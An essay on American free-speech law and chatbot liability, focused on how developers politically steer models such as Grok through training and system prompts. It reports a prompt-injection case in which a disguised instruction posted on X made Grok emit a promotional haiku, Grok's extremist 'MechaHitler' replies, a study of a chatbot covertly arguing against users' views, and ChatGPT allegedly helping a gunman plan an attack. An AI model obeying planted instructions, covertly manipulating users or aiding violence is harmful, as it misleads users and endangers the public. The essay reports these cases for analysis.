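# Is a chatbot's output its company's speech? Legal liability and political steering

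## Who contributes to a chatbot's answer, and how can a company steer its politics?

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are well-known examples. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a passage. American law has not settled whether the replies are the speech of the company that built the model, of the user who asked, or of nobody. The answer affects whether the government may dictate a model's politics, whether the company must pay damages when a reply falsely accuses someone of a crime, and whether a reply that favours a candidate counts as a campaign contribution.

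Lawyers and engineers usually call the text a chatbot generates its "output", and the company that trains the model and sets its default behaviour the "developer". Any claim about who is speaking depends on a claim about who chose what. Many people make choices that affect an output, at different times, and most of them never see it.

### From training text to answer

The developer first gathers text, such as books, web pages, forum posts and computer code. A program then has the model predict each next word or word fragment in this text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers when a prediction is wrong. Strangers wrote nearly all of the text for their own purposes. The developer decides what to collect and what to filter out, but those choices affect any particular answer only indirectly. An engineer who adds more newspapers and drops a few forums cannot foresee how this will change a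 reply about rent control.

A model at this stage can continue text but is poor at conversation. So the developer has people compare or score sample answers, and further training (reinforcement learning) makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also write out principles and have a model grade answers against them. Political choices can enter directly here. The digital-rights group EFF gives an example in its description of a brief it filed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against a chatbot company. A developer can tell raters to reward answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change and mark down answers that deny it, or to do the reverse. Such an instruction sets the model's stance on a topic but not its exact wording, and the model will extend the pattern to questions that no rater saw.

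The next influence on an answer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language that the model receives before every conversation and the user usually does not see. The developer, or a business that has licensed the model for its own service, writes these instructions, which can be as vague as a request for good humour or as exact as a position on a named politician. Editing them changes a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update of the model, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

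Many chatbots also search the web or social media and add what they find to the text the model reads, which lets outsiders influence the answers. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer posted a nonsense keyword and a disguised instruction on the social network X. Anyone who then typed the keyword to Grok, which searches X, received a haiku praising an AI product called Glif, an example recorded on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026). Consultants now sell campaigns advice on getting more favorable chatbot answers about a candidate, according to The New Republic (2026).

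The user is the last contributor and often has the most specific influence. A person who asks for a speech against a fuel tax will generally get one. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, based on everything before it, including the question. The software picks one fragment, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can produce different wording an hour later, and no employee reads the answer before the user does. This is the main difference from a newspaper, where an editor could have cut the sentence.

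### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Political steering means deliberate choices by a developer that make a model's answers favour or disfavour a party, candidate or political view. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is a good place to observe it because users of X can tag Grok and get a public reply, so people notice odd behaviour within hours.

In February 2025, in the year's first episode, users asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation and show its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and xAI removed the line. But in tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men. The Decoder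 infers in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) that xAI may also have used other controls, such as further training, but outsiders could not check this.

On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt again. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For several hours, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's pay or a picture of a dog with passages on "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI said the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts from then on.

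In early July xAI changed Grok's instructions and did not disown the change. It directed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if the evidence supported them. Musk had been complaining publicly that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that soon after the change a user received the answer that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", with a citation to the conservative Heritage Foundation.

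One striking answer proves little, since the user's wording or chance might explain it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes something closer to an experiment. Times reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the prompt of 16 May, but named the left under the prompt of 6 July. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. That comparison is the best evidence that the slant came from the prompt.

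The Times also found that this method of steering is imprecise. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the result. These counts show the direction of each shift but not its size.

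### Slant that nobody ordered

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler", presumably against xAI's wishes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation that an update had brought back some old instructions for 16 hours. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another called for replies that reflected the tone and context of the post, and a third called for replies that sounded human and engaging. xAI concluded that together these instructions had made Grok echo whatever extremism was already in a thread. Willison noticed that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the prompts xAI had published, so published prompts don't always show what the model read. He also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could fully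 explain the behavior, because a similar edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, the way xAI had trained the model was part of the cause.

Grok 4, which xAI released the next day, showed a slant that, according to xAI, no instruction had caused. When asked for an opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. According to the xAI statement in Willison (2025), the model had no opinion of its own but "knew" that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or its owner thought. To fix this, xAI added a line to the prompt: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

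Training text can also tilt a model's politics. Survey raters have perceived nearly every major model, including xAI's, as leaning left, and Meta has attributed the lean to the text available on the internet, as The New Republic notes.

Readers cannot tell from an answer whether its slant was intended or accidental, but the law may treat the two very differently, because many legal rules depend on what somebody chose, knew or meant. Some cases fall in between. An employee's unapproved edit is deliberate, but the company can deny that the decision was its own. A developer that measures a slant and releases the model anyway has also made a choice, though it gave no instruction to produce the slant. A developer that never measures can truthfully say it did not know.

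### How far can a chatbot move opinion?

Steering matters largely because chatbots can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved people by 8.3 points relative to that group. AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than the debaters', and in a separate experiment it was 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers. When the goal was to raise real donations for Save the Children, AI's effect was more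 than three times that of the canvassers.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which weakens the hope that users will notice a slanted answer. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues add that developers could give one side an advantage in persuasion by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

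All of these AI systems were instructed to persuade, and the participants had signed up for a discussion. A steered chatbot would more likely work in the background. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that situation in November in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

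The smaller effect is more relevant to covert steering, and it fits the observation in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that the power AI shows in studies has not appeared in real politics. It should calm the more dramatic fears, but two concerns remain. First, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a slight push in one direction could add up, although a 1-point shift on one economic policy does not imply a 1-point shift in votes. Second, some users ask for political advice outright. The New Republic, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, describes a Californian who uploaded his ballot, with 61 candidates for governor, to Claude and narrowed the race to two within half an hour. It also describes a woman in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Neither experiment tested people who have no firm view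 and ask for one. The influence on them may well be greater than 1 point, but these studies cannot show how much greater.

### Protection and liability

The First Amendment to the US Constitution provides that "Congress shall make no law … abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Courts apply it to every branch of the federal government and to the states. It does not bind private companies, so a user who dislikes Grok's politics has no First Amendment claim against xAI. However, xAI might have a claim against a government that ordered it to change Grok's politics.

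Whether the Constitution protects an output from the government is a separate question from whether somebody must pay for the harm the output does. A newspaper has full protection for its editorials but still owes damages if it knowingly prints a damaging falsehood about a senator. Conversely, a website may owe nothing for a user's libel because a statute, Section 230, generally shields online services from suits over content that other people provide. The two questions overlap because an order to pay damages is itself an act of government, and the First Amendment limits when a court may issue one.

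Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, separated the question of speech from the question of responsibility at a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in September. She thought it fairly clear that chatbots involve speech interests, but an open question who in the chain should be responsible for harm: the company that made the chatbot, the one that deployed it, or perhaps a third that designed its safety policies.

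A developer has an interest in calling a chatbot's output its own speech when a legislature wants to regulate it, and someone else's speech when an injured person sues. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, but a newspaper that claims its articles as its own speech can't call them someone else's when it is sued.

### Candidates for the speaker

The case for treating a chatbot's answer as the company's speech rests on the company's choices in training and in the system prompt. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, argued at the same panel that even a chatbot's sense of humour, or how firmly it pushes back when a user is wrong, is an expressive decision. This argument is strongest when an instruction names a topic and a stance, as Grok's did in May 2025, and weaker when no one at the company planned or foresaw the answer.

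Another view attributes the words to the user, who asked for them and may have specified them closely, or to the outside writers whose work the model learned from or retrieved. Stelzer, for example, has a better claim to the haiku about Glif than xAI does. Users also have a right to receive information, whether or not anyone counts as the speaker. Barthold gave the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans have a right to read.

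The remaining answer is that nobody is speaking. On this view, a program calculates the words and the output is a product's behaviour, like a route from a navigation device, so the rules for defective products fit better than the rules for publishers. EFF objects that if output had no First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, rejected both extremes at the panel. She said that some of what developers do to create a chatbot is expressive and a lot of it is not, and that it is difficult to tell which is which.

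## Is the output protected speech, and whose right is it?

Almost nobody argues that a chatbot has constitutional rights of its own. The law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton come closest. According to Salib (2024), they hold that nothing in existing law rules out such rights for a sufficiently complex AI. Other defenders of protection argue that government interference with the output would restrict the freedom of a person, or of a company made up of persons. They point to the developer's right to express itself through the model, and the user's rights to speak with its help and to read its answers.

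Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, rely on all three and think that the users' rights probably matter more than the creators'. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also puts the reader first, and says that people who dislike technology companies can set the developer's rights aside. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes the users' rights as the minimum that this side of the debate claims. For political steering, though, the developer's right is the interesting one, because a company that deliberately slants its model may want to defend the slant as its own opinion.

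### Editing as expression

The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. In 2021 Texas barred the largest platforms from removing, demoting or labeling a post because of its viewpoint, and Florida passed its own limits on moderation. Trade associations asked the courts to strike down both laws entirely, without waiting for them to be applied in a particular case. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back to the lower courts, mainly because nobody had worked out what the laws covered beyond the best-known feeds.

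Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. She started from older cases which held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to its criticism, and that Massachusetts could not make parade organisers admit a group whose message they did not want. Kagan wrote that a platform makes the same kind of choices when it ranks and removes posts under its own standards. Strangers write the posts, but "the larger offering is the platform's". In her view, it makes no difference that the platform accepts nearly everything, or that no reader would mistake a stranger's post for Facebook's opinion. Texas wanted to correct the mix of views, and this counted against its law, because a state "cannot prohibit speech to improve or better balance the speech market".

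Developers also make choices about what their models will and won't produce. Barthold thinks the principle "extends neatly to AI" because companies select training data, set goals and build filters. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, compares a developer that guides a model's output to a publisher. But a platform chooses among finished posts that people wrote and meant, while a developer chooses a model's tendencies before the model produces any sentences.

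In a footnote, Kagan also declined to rule on feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Facebook and YouTube judged speech by written standards that applied regardless of who was reading, whereas a feed that gives each person whatever that person seems to want involves no such judgment. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, objected that everything Kagan wrote about the two feeds was unnecessary. In his view, the only binding holding was that the trade associations had not yet proved their case against the laws as a whole. Lower courts will probably follow Kagan's reasoning anyway, but a developer that uses it would be relying on an analogy to a passage that three justices did not consider binding.

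### Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in full and wrote separately to list some open questions. She began with an easy case, in which people decide to remove posts that promote a particular candidate and create an algorithm to find them. The First Amendment protects their decision even if no one looks at the individual deletions, because the algorithm only carries out what they chose.

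Barrett then supposed that a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove whatever is "hateful". She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a language model determines what counts as hateful. She did not answer, but wrote that technology may "attenuate the connection" between what a platform does and a person's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. Alito quoted a technology writer who says that the programmers of AI models "don't really understand" why the models decide as they do, and he asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones.

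So four justices had doubts about decisions made by machines. Five justices, including Barrett, supported the part of Kagan's opinion that applied the editing cases to Facebook and YouTube. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* concludes that anyone claiming protection for a machine's decisions has to consider how closely those decisions reflect human choices and evaluations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) says the Court was right to give platforms the same power over their feeds as newspapers have over their pages, but it also treats Barrett's questions as possible exceptions.

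Clay Calvert disputes the relevance of Barrett's remarks to chatbots. In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), he points out that Barrett was asking about software that sorts or deletes other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces new words and was designed by people to hold conversations. This difference is real but does not obviously help the developer. A person wrote the post that a platform's software deletes, but when a chatbot writes a paragraph about abortion, the only connection between the paragraph and anyone at the company is the developer's decisions in training and in the system prompt. Barrett's question about the strength of that connection seems at least as pressing for chatbots.

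*A Free Speech Dilemma* (Mwafulirwa, 2026) recommends that courts look at the evidence in each case. A court would ask whether prompts meaningfully shape the results, whether the output derives from human sources, and whether the system operates independently of human instruction. Mwafulirwa thinks current chatbots still pass this test. On political topics, a court would often have specific evidence to examine, such as the guidelines for raters or successive versions of a system prompt.

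### The user as speaker

If the user is the speaker, it doesn't matter what the developer intended. At the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel, Barthold compared restrictions on chatbots to a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper, which violates the First Amendment even though it doesn't restrict what the articles say. The free-speech group FIRE takes the same position in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, describing AI as a tool of expression like any other. Civil-liberties groups go a little further in some of the arguments listed in the University of San Francisco School of Law's *AI and the First Amendment*, describing users as co-creators whose prompts lead to text the model would not have generated alone.

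Some chatbot output is plainly the user's own speech. If a campaign volunteer has a chatbot draft a speech against a fuel tax, then corrects and delivers it, she is speaking. A law barring chatbots from arguing against fuel taxes would restrict her much as a law against speechwriters would. The argument is weaker when the user contributes less. Someone who asks which of two candidates is more honest contributes only a question, and it would be odd to call the reply her own expression when she asked because she didn't know.

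*Of Slop and Swarms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, tests the limit of speech protection with a hypothetical case. A man named Thaler tells his "Creativity Machine" to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system picks the targets, writes and posts thousands of attack messages, and keeps the ones that spread best. A state then bans autonomous AI electioneering. Thaler chose the goal but none of the words, which puts him in much the same position as the platform owners in Barrett's example, who wanted hateful posts removed and left the rest to software.

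Steering can also interfere with the user's own expression. If a hidden instruction slants the volunteer's speech, the speech is less her own than it would otherwise have been. But she has no constitutional claim against a private developer.

### The right to receive, and *Garcia*

The Supreme Court has sometimes protected readers when the writer had no rights to assert. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law requiring people to confirm to the post office that they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. Barthold cites *Lamont* along with cases on leafleting, reading at home and internet access, and argues that a restriction on AI output is an attack on the citizen who wants to read it. EFF, describing its brief in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, likewise says that the right to receive speech holds "even when the speaker would have no independent right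 to say it".

*Garcia* was one of the first cases in which this argument came before a judge. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google for wrongful death and negligence, among other claims. Character Technologies filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a court to end a case early even assuming the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The company's main First Amendment argument was that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

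*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains why a company might prefer to rely on the listener's right rather than claim the output as its own speech. This defense doesn't require the company to say who the speaker is, so it can still deny being the publisher if someone sues it for defamation. In Goldman's view, Character AI gave up some of its best arguments by taking this approach and confused the judge about whose expression was at stake.

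*Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) recounts how Garcia's lawyers relied on a 1980s appeals court decision about Blackie the Talking Cat. Blackie's owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech and objected to paying for a business licence. The judges declined to hear a free-speech claim on Blackie's behalf because he was not a "person". Character Technologies replied that the passage was three sentences in a humorous footnote and did not deal with listeners. The reply is sound, because a cat's lack of rights does not settle what people may listen to.

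Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Character Technologies had pointed to video games and other protected media, but she thought it had not explained how a chatbot resembled them: "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." She also drew on Barrett's concurrence. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) reports that she still allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, and found that the users had a right to receive the chatbots' "speech". That right is of little use to the company until a court agrees that the output is speech.

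Conway let most of the claims go forward. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the output of the company's language models is speech, and left the constitutional question until after the parties had gathered evidence. Some accounts made the ruling sound broader, including a Courthouse News report that she had said the models "are not speech".

The case never reached that stage. Character Technologies asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, with support from EFF, FIRE and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). Conway refused because she thought the question needed more facts. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies agreed "in principle" in January 2026 to settle several suits over harm to teenagers. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported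 that Conway's court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit. By April, Barthold was describing the case as settled. No appeals court reviewed the order, and a trial judge's provisional doubt does not bind other courts.

Calvert pointed out that Conway was considering the users' right to receive speech but tested it with Barrett's questions about whether a platform's owners had made an editorial choice. If the right belongs to the reader, the owners' choices should not decide the matter. This is a good criticism of the order, but the argument from listeners' rights still has a gap. Somebody wrote the propaganda in *Lamont* and meant it, and Aristotle, Barthold's example at the panel, also meant what he wrote. Such cases establish that a reader can have a right to words even when their author has no speech rights, which leaves open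 whether the right extends to words without an author.

### Must somebody mean it?

Several scholars think that last step fails. According to Salib's abstract, when an AI system produces text "no one thereby communicates". Salib argues that the output is not the speech of the model, the developer or the user, and would place it in categories that the First Amendment protects less strongly. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a similar result through what they call speech certainty. Under their definition, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, something is "only speech if the speaker knows what he said when he said it", and no one at a developer knows what a model is about to write. In Lawfare, David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that frontier models have no communicative intent and therefore produce no speech.

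Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families suing Character.AI, called generative AI "purely a process of statistical correlation" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). He said that once a company has set some rough parameters, the chatbot is "on its own".

The defenders have a fairly strong reply on intent. Garcia's lawyers had cited *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Supreme Court asked whether the speaker intended to convey a particular message. That case was about burning a flag, and a court needs some such test to decide whether an act is expressive. Character Technologies argued that words are "pure speech" and need no such test. The parade case also supports the defenders, because the organisers kept their right to exclude a group even though their parade had no particular message.

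Speech certainty is a more demanding standard, and it may exclude too much. Austin and Levy apply it to all output of algorithms that rely on gradient descent, the standard mathematical method for training neural networks. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of "hate speech content" from its News Feed in one quarter of 2021. Nobody there can have known every one of those decisions when it took effect, but in *Moody* Kagan treated removals like these as part of the platform's expression. Austin and Levy could answer that people wrote the posts and the standards for removing them, while no person composes a chatbot's sentence. That answer works for a reply nobody planned, but it is much less convincing when an employee has written down the position the model is to take.

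Calvert and Becca Branum of CDT both compare chatbots with video games. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that games are speech even though the player determines how the story goes. Justice Antonin Scalia noted that choose-your-own-adventure books had long let young readers do the same. The comparison answers the objection that users influence the output. It does less to resolve the question of authorship, because a person had written every page of those books before anyone read them.

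The TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in its brief against Character Technologies that copyright offers a better parallel, because copyright law doesn't protect what a machine creates without a human author. But copyright rewards authors, and withholding it from a machine takes nothing from readers. The First Amendment instead limits government. If a state forbade chatbots to mention a scandal, readers would lose the information whether or not the output had an author.

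The defenders of protection are most persuasive when they describe what governments could do without it. Branum warned that a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. Even Megan Iorio of EPIC, who rejects blanket protection, told the Internet Caucus panel that officials who want to control which viewpoints people see are probably the largest First Amendment danger in this field. An argument from bad consequences can't prove that statistical text is speech, but it does suggest that a court should consider the government's aim as well as how the text was produced. Salib's position leaves some room for this because it allows weaker protection rather than none.

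Full protection would not make developers immune from liability. According to AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, the usual exceptions for incitement, true threats and obscenity apply to a chatbot's output. A law aimed at the message would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that something can be speech and also be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. EFF also accepts regulation, as long as lawmakers tailor it to the harm.

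### The Florida State University suits

With *Garcia* settled, the dispute has moved to another Florida case. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information on when and where he would find the most victims and what type of gun and ammunition to use. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

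OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow argues that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss three suits together, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

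The listener's right looks different here than in *Garcia* because many people have a legitimate reason to ask about ammunition or when a campus is busy, and a rule against answering would affect all of them. The plaintiffs can reply that they object to how a company ran its service for one man who was planning a murder. If the court accepts that description, it could allow the suits without deciding whether facts about ammunition are protected speech.

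The dispute over whether a chatbot is a "product" also matters for political slant. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for those that arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Eric Goldman's blog calls that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Barthold thinks the label changes nothing, because books and films are products too. But if courts keep Conway's distinction, a complaint about political slant, such as a claim that Grok is defective because it favours Republicans, would seem to concern ideas rather than defects.

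### Does steering strengthen the company's claim?

When a company deliberately steers a chatbot, it makes the kind of human choice that Barrett was looking for. Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump is close to her easy case, in which people decide what to leave out and software carries out the decision. That strengthens the company's claim that the answers are its speech. But xAI would have struggled to make this argument then because it blamed an employee for the instruction, and a company that disowns an instruction can't easily defend it as its own opinion.

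xAI did not disown the instructions of July 2025, but they were vaguer and left the model to work out the details. That is closer to handing an AI tool the reins. Some of Grok's answers in the New York Times test even moved to the left, which is unlikely to have been what Musk wanted. It seems more accurate to say that xAI expressed a policy than that it expressed each answer. *Moody* fits this reading, since Kagan found the platforms' expression in their standards and in the feed as a whole. A developer could use it against a law that overrode its policy, a kind of claim that xAI has since brought against Colorado. The same reading is less useful to a company facing a lawsuit over a single false sentence.

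A developer can make an expressive choice without taking sides. Kagan wrote that it is "as much an editorial choice" to carry everything except a few categories as to carry only those few. By the same logic, a company that tells its raters to prefer answers giving the best case for each party has decided what kind of conversation its chatbot will offer. A government order to favour one party would override that decision, as an order to be neutral would override Grok's slant.

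The developer with the weakest claim to protection is one that has no policy on politics and trains its model towards whatever users rate highly. Such a model resembles the feeds Kagan set aside in her footnote. Illinois relied on the question she left open in a suit against TikTok, as Harvard JOLT Digest describes. The state alleged that TikTok's algorithm aimed only to keep people on the app, regardless of the videos' subject, and the suit survived a motion to dismiss on First Amendment grounds. Barthold would reply on behalf of chatbots that even deciding how agreeable to make a model is expressive. That may be true, but the decision expresses little about abortion or taxes, and a court could protect it without finding that the developer had conveyed any message on those subjects.

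Even deliberate steering may not help developers based abroad. Barrett noted that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, and she asked whether it would matter if Americans carried out decisions made by foreign executives. A Chinese developer that slants its model from Beijing might have no First Amendment right of its own to assert in an American court, though its American users could still invoke *Lamont*.

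If courts base protection on the developer's expression, they will reward a company for choosing a political character for its model and keeping proof of the choice. A partisan character and an even-handed one would get the same protection, and a company that never examined its model's politics would get less. If courts instead base protection on the listener's right, the government would be equally restrained in all of these cases, and a company would gain no extra protection by examining its model. On Salib's view, output with a deliberate slant would get no stronger protection than output with an accidental one.

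Neither the developer's right nor the listener's depends on telling users about the steering, though publishing the rules makes the developer's right easier to prove. Kagan could cite Facebook's and YouTube's public standards to show that the companies had made choices. A developer with a secret system prompt could make the same argument, but it would have to show the prompt to a judge.

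## May the government require or forbid a political slant by law?

A state might order every chatbot to treat the two main parties even-handedly and fine developers whose models favored either party. How strictly a court examined this law would depend on whether a chatbot's output is speech, a question *Garcia* left open.

If a chatbot's output is its company's speech, a law requiring politically even-handed answers would be hard to defend. Officials would have to read the answers to decide which ones broke the rule, so the law would regulate speech by its content. It would also make developers include views they might prefer to leave out, which lawyers call compelled speech. A law against only one kind of slant, such as answers that favour Democrats, would be even harder to defend because it would treat speech differently based on the opinion it expresses. Courts almost never allow this,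 which is known as viewpoint discrimination. Both laws would normally face strict scrutiny, but the even-handedness law might fail even a more lenient test, since the Supreme Court thought in *Moody* that Texas's attempt to balance social media feeds would fail one.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, points to a precedent involving a search engine, which is in some ways closer to a chatbot than a social media feed is. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), the plaintiffs accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of censoring pro-democracy material. A federal court in New York refused to apply a state anti-discrimination law to the results, because this would have overridden the search engine's editorial discretion. Like a chatbot, a search engine responds to a user's question without an employee checking the response, and the alleged slant was political. Unlike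 a chatbot, however, Baidu was ranking what people had written, as Facebook does.

A legislature could not easily avoid this problem by requiring accuracy instead of balance. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a plurality of the justices rejected any general First Amendment exception for false statements. A state can punish some falsehoods, such as fraud and defamation, but not merely because they are untrue.

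If the output is the behaviour of a product rather than speech, the state has a much stronger case. A court would ask only whether the law was a rational way to pursue a legitimate goal, and nearly every law passes that test. Developers could still object on grounds other than speech, for example that nobody can tell what "even-handed" requires.

### What readers keep if the output is a product

The listener's right might still matter under the product view, because a government can violate the First Amendment by regulating something that isn't speech in order to suppress an idea. For example, a city may ban bonfires, but it may not ban only those in which protesters burn a flag. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to insults likely to start a fight, which a city may ban altogether. The Court struck down St. Paul's ordinance because it banned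 only those about race, religion and a few other subjects.

These cases could support a challenge to a law that forbade chatbots to criticise the governor, because the state would be trying to keep an opinion from the public, whatever the legal status of the text. The argument is good but might fail. People who burn flags or shout insults mean something by it, and a court that had found no speech in a chatbot's answer might also find no idea for the state to suppress.

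The same right protects readers much less from a law requiring balance. A rule that every answer about abortion must include the other side's best argument gives readers more information, rather than taking it away as a ban on criticism does. The campaign volunteer could still object that the rule spoiled her speech against a fuel tax, but someone who had only asked a question would have a weaker complaint. So if courts treated chatbots as products, readers would probably have some protection from censorship but little from compulsory balance.

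### xAI's suit against Colorado

The closest thing to a test case is *X.AI v. Weiser*, although it concerns a law about decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The bill defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours a person or group. Developers also had to disclose how they evaluated and reduced the risk, and each violation could cost them $20,000.

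The definition had an exception for measures meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI based much of its case on that exception. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April against Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, xAI argued that the state was forbidding differential treatment it disliked while promoting a kind it favoured. The company said it would have to make Grok's output conform to a contested view of race and fairness to comply. It relied on compelled-speech cases such as *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites whose message she rejected.

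xAI also told the court that it had designed Grok to answer to "only evidence and reason". That is hard to square with the instruction of February 2025 to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. But a company does not lose its First Amendment rights by calling its opinions objective, as newspapers have done for a long time.

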